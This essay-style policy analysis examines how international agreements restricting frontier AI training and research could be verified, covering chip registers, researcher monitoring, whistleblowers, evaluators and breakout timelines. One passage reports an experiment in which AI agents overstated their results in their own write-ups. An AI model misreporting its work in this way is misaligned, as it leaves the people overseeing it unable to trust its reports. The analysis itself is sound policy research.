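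The review matters more under a loose cap than under a strict one. At the speeds assumed earlier, a hidden cluster of 500 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a monitored data centre could lawfully do a run 26 times as large, so the review would deny the laboratory a much larger run than it could do in secret. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the hidden cluster could already exceed any lawful run, so the review would not deny the laboratory a larger one. The review would still hold back a laboratory with only 16 H100s, which could perform about an eighth of MIRI's limit in 90 days.

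The review also keeps the laboratory from testing its ideas in large declared runs, which is useful if many methods that work in small experiments work less well in larger ones. But as Scher acknowledges, it has no effect on a laboratory that both develops its methods and trains its models in secret. It would also miss techniques that improve a finished model's performance, because they involve no training.

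Inspectors can't recognise a new method unless they know the old ones, many of which are company secrets. A company could pass off a new discovery as something it had used privately for years. To prevent this, companies could register their existing methods when the agreement starts. Each company would then have to decide whether to reveal its best techniques to inspectors or give up using them.

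### Objections to restricting research

Harack and colleagues judge that compute, as a physical asset, is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. An algorithm has no serial number and needs no factory, and someone who knows a better one can explain it in a conversation. So in practice, a government that wants to control algorithms has to control what people do and say. Scher concedes that the secrets behind better algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

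Scher replies that a ban can work without catching everyone. Most researchers and companies obey the law, and investors avoid illegal projects, so Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would extend a tenfold safety margin from 25 months, at the threefold rate, to about 21 years. That is probably too optimistic, since the first researchers on a problem tend to find the easiest improvements. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the margin would last less than seven years. Even that would be a large gain for a rule that many people could break without being caught. However, the remaining effort might well belong to a government with a secret project, the violator that other governments fear most.

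Vague definitions are a problem for anyone who wants to obey the rules. Scher and colleagues answer that the Research Controls division can clarify and update them. This is better than the secret list behind the American "born secret" rule. But a hidden laboratory could learn what to try from a public list that explained exactly which training methods were too effective to permit. The division could give private rulings instead, though other researchers would then learn less from each case.

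Companies will object that inspectors could learn their trade secrets. Automated review partly addresses this, because the code can stay hidden from inspectors unless the reviewing model raises an alarm. It is much less helpful if false alarms are common, or if one side suspects the other of tampering with the model.

Restrictions would also limit ordinary science and speech, since the draft forbids teaching and publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues reply that they have kept the restricted area to a narrow part of science, though it may have to cover a fairly broad part of AI. They also cite precedents. Since 1951 the US government has been able to order inventors not to disclose or even use an invention, and it has issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography patents. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some dangerous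 experiments with recombinant DNA.

These precedents show that such limits are possible, but they offer little evidence about whether courts would uphold this one. The American disputes over born-secret information and encryption exports did not settle that question. Asilomar relied on scientists' consent, whereas many AI researchers reject the idea that their work should stop. Scher warns that governments could also misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That risk is greatest for methods that monitor individuals and smaller for reviewing the code in a large training run.

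### The dispute over cryptography research

In late 2026 the US government tried to restrain one kind of AI research without a treaty. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked AI companies to pause work on cryptography. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traces the request to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

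The New York Times revealed on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further research confined to a small team that worked closely with the agency.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded with a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer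 Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wants researchers to be careful about what they disclose but not to slow down discovery. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so research that finds weaknesses early makes everyone safer. Goldwasser also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is common among cryptographers.

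The first part of that argument does not apply well to frontier AI. When researchers find a weak code, its users can switch to a stronger one, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. There is no similar remedy once someone finds a more efficient way to train models. The point about containment applies better, since two rival companies found weaknesses independently within months. But both had some of the world's most capable models, so this is weaker evidence of what a small laboratory could find.

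Reports conflict on whether the companies stopped. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that all three paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's almost at a standstill in November. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), said the joint statement appeared to confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic were still running encryption tests. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied.

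Part of the confusion may be over what counts as a pause. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* describes a message in which OpenAI's research chief told staff not to ask the company's models about cryptography. The work continued on a need-to-know basis. The message was reported on the day Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the newer cryptographic standards and was among the topics OpenAI's staff were supposed to avoid. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, and it may have finished the research before any pause. Even so, the two companies were treating the same subject differently.

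The NSA is considering rules that resemble controlled research under Article VIII. According to Reuters, they would require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work, limit what commercial users can ask models to do, and give the agency a first look at important findings. The agency has advantages that treaty inspectors would lack. It is dealing with a few companies in its own country and, according to VandeHei, already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. It also has to satisfy only its own government. Secrecy suited American officials, who feared that China could steal the research, but under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would need to see enough of American companies' work to confirm that the research had stopped.

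## Can the people who build frontier AI be monitored?

The NSA proposed using security clearances to control who may do sensitive code-breaking research. An agreement on frontier AI could also involve people directly, in three ways. Governments could control what people do, for instance by barring former frontier researchers from certain jobs. Inspectors could question people about what they have seen. Inspectors could also work inside a laboratory and watch what happens there.

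A job ban works only on people a government knows about and can punish. A source has to know about the violation and want to report it. An inspector needs access and enough expertise to understand what the staff are doing.

### How many people matter?

Article IX of MIRI's draft agreement, on verifying research bans, assumes that few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors listed for six models, from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't give enough detail. Many people in the field believe only a few hundred are critical. David Luan, who ran an Amazon research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be relied on to turn a very large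 computing budget into a frontier model.

The table shows how the workload grows with the size of the group if inspectors interview everyone in it once a year. It assumes one interviewer can prepare, hold and write up four interviews a week for 45 weeks, or 180 a year.

| Group | Estimated size | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier models | Hundreds | 1 to 5 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 28 |
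| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 390 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 5,600 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | At least 5,600, perhaps over 100,000 |

These sizes date from 2025, and companies count contributors differently. Baker and colleagues found 85 "core contributors" listed for GPT-4 and 712 for Google's first Gemini models.

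Inspectors could easily interview 5,000 people a year, but a list that short leaves out new graduates, engineers from neighbouring fields and anyone a government has trained in secret. A longer list misses more people in absolute terms. If inspectors knew 99% of the 70,000 conference-goers, they would still miss 700 people, several times the number Luan thinks could build a frontier model.

The right list of people to monitor also depends on the rule being verified. To find a hidden data centre, inspectors would do better to talk to the people who built it, supplied its chips or paid its bills, most of whom have never attended an AI conference. A government that wanted to defeat the security features on AI chips would need specialists in attacking hardware, who are few. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate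 students. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. Inspectors could plausibly get to know most of them.

### Employment records and interviews

Under Article IX, each member would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers who work close to the restricted area, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. International inspectors could then monitor where people with experience in restricted research work. They might ask each person to report any change of employer, and check these reports against tax records and publications.

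The most useful sign of forbidden work would be an expert who leaves a known job and does not turn up in another. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A halt in publication is weaker evidence in AI, because companies already keep much of their research secret. A government could also leave its experts in their official jobs and have them do the forbidden work there, much as weapons scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat program passed for ordinary microbiologists.

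American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews. They could question several members of a team separately about the same month's work, then check the answers against each other and against the record of what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to an agreed list, to reveal as few trade secrets as possible. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the plants they visit.

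Article IX allows the researcher's own government to oversee the interview, to guard against misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign pressure, but the researcher may be afraid to tell the truth in front of their own government's officials. Iraqi weapons staff spoke more freely once their government had fallen. Inspectors would learn more from private interviews, but governments would be more reluctant to allow them.

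### Making it safe to report a violation

A whistleblower has to reach the inspectors without getting caught. Ordinary private communication tools, such as the Tor network, don't protect someone whose computer is compromised or whose room has a hidden camera. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not give anyone away.

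In the building, employees could read the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's supervisors can see. An engineer who has never heard of a secret project might still notice that a declared training run used more chips than the company reported. A government could send impostors or leave out the employees who know the most. To catch this, inspectors could look up employees' publications, test whether they understand their supposed jobs, and check that the team is a normal size for its work.

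The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, offers a model for paying informants. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, lets them report anonymously and protects them from retaliation. Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, and Baker and colleagues put the 2023 payments at about $600 million.

The SEC funds its rewards from penalties, but a government caught running a secret AI project might well refuse to pay any. Treaty members would therefore need a separate fund. Rewards also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after inspectors have independently confirmed a report. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments may see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

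Article X of the draft relies mainly on protecting whistleblowers. It would void any contract that stops an employee from reporting a violation, treat retaliation as a violation, and require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The United States has made similar offers by law. A 1949 act let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 act provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists with weapons expertise.

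A whistleblower's report is of limited use if nobody can follow it up. Article X of MIRI's proposed agreement allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the agreement's executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets either country veto an inspection of its own territory, which would leave whistleblowers with the least support against the two governments most able to cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto.

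Two existing laws give AI staff narrower protection, and neither was written to let an engineer tell a foreign inspector about an undeclared training run. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees whose job at a frontier developer is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

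### Signed statements and resident auditors

Companies could also have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way or planned. Scher models this on the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, under which the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies certify their accounts and face criminal penalties for lying. Such attestations cost little, and a company couldn't break the rules without asking several people to take a personal risk. Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary, and a government that ordered the violation could promise the signatories immunity.

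Resident auditors would rely less on what employees choose to say. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, usually two at each, to watch daily operations. An auditor in an AI laboratory could similarly sit in on meetings, read research plans and notice when a team stopped talking about its work. But the nuclear inspectors work for the government that licenses the plants, whereas Article IX would put Chinese auditors inside American AI companies and American auditors inside Chinese ones. Each side would have good reason to suspect the other's auditors of spying.

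The closest thing to a trial of such monitoring took place at Anthropic in 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks comes to only about half a year's work for one person. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

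METR's review was enough to correct Anthropic's public account of its progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's finding that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated how much its progress was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

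But Anthropic had invited METR and kept the right to remove non-public information from the findings. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, and treaty inspectors would face it at every laboratory. A rival government would be unlikely to accept conclusions without the evidence unless its own experts had seen it. Anthropic has separately promised to host outside evaluators on a continuing basis, but they too would be working at a company that wants them there.

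### Could a government hide a loyal team?

Harack and colleagues, led by researchers at Oxford, doubt that rival governments could rely on controls over personnel. A government could give a full and truthful account of how it hires, vets and supervises its AI researchers, but it could not prove that it isn't giving some of them secret orders or threatening them. It also could not prove that it has no other researchers, so inspectors could monitor everyone it declared and still miss a secret team.

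Harack and colleagues see the same weakness in interviews and whistleblower schemes. A government that plans a violation chooses who takes part, so it can pick loyal people, keep them away from inspectors and threaten their relatives. Harack and colleagues consider a scheme in which each employee visits a neutral building and gives inspectors a single yes or no, and both governments see only the combined result. This would protect secrets, but the government would still decide who knew about the violation. They conclude that whistleblower schemes can help in open settings, such as university research in a free country, but not with armies or secret state projects. They also expect governments to refuse thorough interviews when the stakes are high, because one careless answer could reveal a military secret.

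Scher, however, judges that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective way to find covert projects. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Harack and colleagues ask whether monitoring people can give one rival well-founded confidence in another, whereas Scher compares ways to look for a secret laboratory, the best of which may still fail most of the time. Scher also co-authored the Oxford report, although its co-authors did not all have to agree with every claim in it.

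The chance that an insider would report a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. It can be estimated with the formula that nuclear inspectors use for sampling containers. If 300 people know, and each has a 1% chance of reporting the violation in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is 95%. With 20 people it is 18%. If careful vetting cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 26% for the large team and 2% for the small one. The Soviet biological weapons programme had roughly one defection that revealed it per 45,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of exposure each year. The formula assumes that people decide independently, which overstates the chance of exposure when a government has chosen all of them for their loyalty.

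The Oxford objection is strong for a small state project but much weaker for a company with hundreds of engineers who never agreed to break the law. AI researchers may also be more willing to talk than Soviet microbiologists were because, as Scher and colleagues point out, some would fear that the project could lead to human extinction. Even if no one comes forward, intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit agents and look for payments that suggest someone is renting chips or hiring specialists.

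Harack and colleagues would rather focus on hardware, because counting all the advanced chips is far easier than listing everyone who might know something. This argument is persuasive for large training runs but less so for research on a handful of chips, where inspectors may have no hardware evidence and even an unreliable witness would help.

### Surveillance, coercion and freedom of movement

Inspectors could try to make up for a lack of witnesses by watching researchers more closely. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on work computers, secure offices where phones aren't allowed, and polygraph tests. Intelligence agencies and some companies already impose such measures on their own staff, but having foreign inspectors oversee them would be new.

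Screening researchers with polygraphs could cast suspicion on many innocent people. The CIA and NSA require polygraphs, but scientists have not established that they work for screening. Suppose a test caught 90% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. If ten of 5,000 researchers were doing forbidden work, the test would catch nine of them and wrongly flag 499 others. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be worth following up. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

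AI systems could watch key researchers continuously and report only violations. Harack and colleagues doubt that this would work between rivals. Such a system would have access to a country's most sensitive work, so foreign intelligence services would try to break into it. It also couldn't show whether there were other researchers who weren't being monitored.

Governments may also want to control where researchers go. The Manhattan Project restricted its scientists' travel and contacts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal secrets. American export law doesn't stop researchers from travelling, but it treats sharing a controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, which may require a licence even when both people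 are in the same American office.

Travel limits can keep an expert from joining a secret project abroad, but they also undermine the asylum provisions in Article X, because a researcher who can't leave the country can't seek protection elsewhere. Foreign governments could not easily tell whether a travel ban was meant to enforce the agreement or to hide a violation. Harack and colleagues add that liberal countries would find extreme limits on personal freedom politically difficult.

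Paying researchers to do permitted work is less coercive. Scher and colleagues mention the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War and the Moscow centre that funded former Soviet weapons scientists. Guaranteeing 5,000 researchers $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion annually, which is a lot for an inspectorate but little compared with the $120 billion it might cost to replace insecure chips. The payments would remove one motive for joining a secret project, but they would not deter people who joined out of patriotism.

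A register of researchers and their contacts could help a government silence critics. Scher counts whistleblower channels among the measures least open to such misuse. A government could limit the danger by starting with protected reporting and voluntary employment support, and by requiring court approval to search homes or private devices.

### How many people will AI research still need?

Monitoring people works best when a violation takes hundreds of them, and AI is reducing the human work involved. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers,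 it got 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

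This speed-up could make a secret team smaller. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast and AI supplied 80% of the increase, it would have progressed 1.2 times as fast without that extra help, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. If progress depended only on skilled labour, 90 people could now do what once took Luan's 150. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. On that figure, 13 people would be enough. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster to the same degree. If each person had a 1% chance of disclosing the project in a given year, the yearly chance of a report would fall from 78% with 150 people to 60% with 90 and 12% with 13.

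OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests which jobs are disappearing first. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. Part of the gain may have come from researchers handing over different tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which happens to match the cut from 150 people to 90.

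The engineers who watch over long training runs are the people who would notice an undeclared one. A company may need fewer people for the later stages of training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out those stages on a smaller model by itself, from a fairly vague instruction.

People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their lead for long.

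*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested invention more directly. It asked AI agents to find a new training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

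This is only one invention, and the agents might have done better with a different one. But if the result holds more widely, a project that must discover new methods still needs a few gifted researchers, and inspectors should keep track of them even as engineers become less necessary. A project that only trains a forbidden model with known methods may need hardly any gifted researchers. Scher expects that once models are good enough at AI research, a violator will need only compute, which would make lists of experts nearly useless for finding violators.

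Even then, officials would have to order the violation, and technicians would have to build and maintain the data centre. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to train AI research agents to refuse forbidden work and report it to inspectors. A government could remove that behaviour or leave it out, but it would need someone to do so, and that person could disclose it.

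## How should monitoring be combined for different kinds of agreement?

Every kind of monitoring costs money and exposes secrets, so an agreement should require only the evidence needed to check compliance with it. A government that wants notice of large training runs has no reason to question a rival's researchers. If it wants a halt to research, it will need more evidence than chip counts. The table gives a sensible combination of monitoring for each restriction.

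| Restriction | Indispensable | Supporting | Unnecessary | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large runs | Records of computing from developers and their suppliers | Outside auditors, whistleblowers | Checks on research | California's SB 53 |
| Cap on training runs | A register of chips and evidence of what they do | Intelligence and whistleblowers to find other chips, tests of new models | Lists of researchers | The training limits in MIRI's draft |
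| Required wait | Evaluators inside the company, records of which model staff use | Chip records, tests of new models | A worldwide chip count, limits on training methods | Amodei's 60 to 90 days |
| Halt that covers research | Chip monitoring and monitoring of skilled people | Code review, intelligence | Surveillance of home computers | MIRI's full draft |

### Notice rules and caps

A notice rule needs the least monitoring because the run itself is legal and a company gains little by hiding it. If hiding a run is worth a tenth of the penalty, a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A government that wants to hide its progress from a rival gains more and needs closer monitoring.

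SB 53 is a disclosure law rather than a true notice rule. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check what they say. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. That problem is serious for a written assessment of danger, but less so for a FLOP figure, which an auditor can compare with a cloud provider's bill.

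A cap needs the full register of chips, because a violator will use any that are missing from it. At registered sites, inspectors need to establish, for example, that certain chips are only doing inference, or that a training run uses the agreed code and data. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo gives both as examples of claims that the monitoring equipment it builds might one day prove. Amodo therefore has an interest in the idea.

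Governments can cap training without restricting research, but they then need to track how quickly research is weakening the cap. Article XIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the treaty's technical body test models trained within the limits. If this year's models do much better than last year's with the same compute, the body can lower the threshold. The tests would not reveal a method that only a violator knew about, which is one reason to set the threshold well below the dangerous level.

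### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's plan for American legislation combines the wait with other rules that would help officials to enforce it. It would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks before they began training a new frontier model, used it internally or released it, and would make serious incidents public.
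- A government agency, or auditors it approved, would test models and could block their training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- The agency could stop the training or use of a model whose safety and security did not match its capabilities.

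The wait cannot be verified without the evaluators, because whether a request to the new model is lawful can depend on its purpose. They could check which model the engineers' coding tools were using, read a sample of requests, and ask staff what they were working on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They may see less than he suggests. According to Zvi, companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, in order to protect intellectual property.

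Chip records could confirm when training ended, which is when the 14 days of Anthropic's trial begin. They would also show whether engineers had been using a nearly finished version of the model before the wait began, a loophole that a law would have to close. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. If a new model can run in only a few places, evaluators have fewer logs to read.

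A company is unlikely to build a secret data centre to start two months early, so a domestic waiting rule does not need a worldwide count of chips. The wait would be much harder to check between rival governments, because each would want its own evaluators to read the other's requests.

Some American lawmakers think a wait is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Monitoring such a ban would be much more like monitoring a halt.

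### A halt in stages

A halt that covers research requires monitoring chips to stop large training runs, and monitoring people because a few researchers with a few chips can break the research rules without leaving much evidence in hardware. Inspectors would also review code at declared companies. The limits on research would still be less well verified than the limits on training, and governments should know this before they sign.

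Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept their whole draft at once, so they propose stages that begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and add more demanding commitments as political support grows. This order also suits monitoring. Governments could start by declaring their large data centres and recording chip sales, which a notice rule would need anyway, then let inspectors check how the chips are used, and bring in research restrictions last. The risk is that each stage takes years. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments come to see AI as a strategic weapon, so the chip register is the most urgent stage.

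A shorter halt could work without the research rules. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development for a couple of years. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A threshold with a hundredfold margin would remain effective throughout a pause of that length, even at the faster estimate of algorithmic progress, unless someone made a large and sudden discovery.

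According to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blogger's survey of the field (David (in Somerville), 2026), governments that wanted to pause training immediately would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Confirming that a building is drawing almost no power is much easier than working out what its chips are computing. But a shutdown would also cut off everyone who uses existing models. Better monitoring tools would let data centres reopen for permitted work, so the tools' main benefit may be making a halt less disruptive.

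### Layers that fail together

Suppose three methods detect a violation with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%. If they work independently, all three miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so together they detect it 79% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, the two weaker methods catch nothing that the strongest misses, and the combined chance of detection is still 50%.

Several AI monitoring methods share a cause of failure. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by what they depend on, which helps in looking for such causes. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, some need its permission, and some need rules about the hardware. The table below extends that idea to the methods covered so far.

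| Cause of failure | Methods that fail together | Methods that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are missing from the register | Job logs, power sensors, network taps, location checks | Satellites, spies, a builder who reports the site |
| Someone breaks the chips' secure hardware | Signed job records, location checks, chips that refuse forbidden jobs | Power sensors, visits |
| The government picks a loyal team | Whistleblowers, interviews, signed statements | Chip records, satellites, intercepted messages |
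| The host country ends access | Visits, interviews, resident auditors | Satellites, spies, defectors |
| Better methods shrink the violation | Satellites, purchase records, witnesses from a large staff | A spy or defector, with luck |

A country can suddenly end several kinds of monitoring in quick succession. In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled the agency's cameras and expelled its inspectors.

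An inspectorate with money for one more method should therefore spend it where the others are weakest. Suppose the three methods above detect 79% of violations at registered sites and none elsewhere, and there is a 40% chance that a violator uses an unregistered site. The overall chance of detection is 0.6 × 79%, or 47%. Adding a fourth sensor that catches half of all violations at registered sites raises this to 54%, while adding an intelligence effort that catches 30% of violations at unregistered sites raises it to 59%. The sensor has a higher detection rate but adds less, because the existing methods would already have caught most of the violations it detects.

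### Detection has to come before breakout

An agreement on training protects its members only if the following holds:

time to notice + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time

For a site with 100,000 H100s, breakout would take only 12 days, the time needed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at the speeds assumed earlier. MIRI's draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Inspectors could then demand access within 24 hours. If monitors noticed the run on day 3, the explanation would arrive by day 8 and the inspectors by day 9, leaving governments three days to decide what to do. If monitors noticed it on day 7, the run would be over before inspectors arrived. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about four months, so this procedure would be fast enough.

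The largest sites therefore need a rule that applies without debate, such as MIRI's requirement to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The country could explain itself while the chips were off. A low threshold also helps. The same 100,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours, too quickly for any procedure to stop them. But if the real danger starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, governments would still have most of the 12 days needed to reach that level.

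Scher and colleagues concede that leaving AI chips intact keeps breakout time short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can still use existing models, and relies on strong verification and governments' willingness to enforce the rules.

A waiting period has almost no breakout time, since an engineer can break it with one request. But the benefit of using a better model builds up over weeks of research, so evaluators who discover a breach on day 20 can still prevent most of that benefit. The obvious penalty is to restart or extend the wait, which denies the company what it hoped to gain.

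### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm should first trigger another check, preferably by a method that fails for different reasons. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and the monitoring system raises an alarm for 79% of countries that cheat and 10% of those that comply. After one alarm, the chance that the country is cheating is 29%, so imposing sanctions at that point would usually punish a country that had complied. If a second, independent check of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 77%.

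MIRI's draft treaty lets its executive council respond to a confirmed violation by requiring more monitoring, making the country give up hardware or calling for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII also allows members to sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A member that did so would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the others would agree not to retaliate.

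Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and makes such attacks harder to misuse. That may be right about a small country outside the agreement, but China and the United States seem very unlikely to accept an air strike on their own territory because the agreement allowed it. Between nuclear powers, the realistic penalty for a serious violation is that the other side resumes training too. That is a strong penalty if the two are level, but not if the violator has already gained a long lead.

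### Who should inspect?

Under the missile treaties, each superpower sent its own inspectors to the other. A government trusts its own experts, and they have strong reasons to search thoroughly, but also to spy. The arrangement is also hard to extend to the many other countries that host data centres.

An international agency can cover all of those countries under the same rules, as the IAEA does. Smaller states find this easier to accept than inspection by a superpower. But such an agency depends on governments for its budget and intelligence, and a government that doubts its findings may ignore them, as the United States did over Iraq in 2003.

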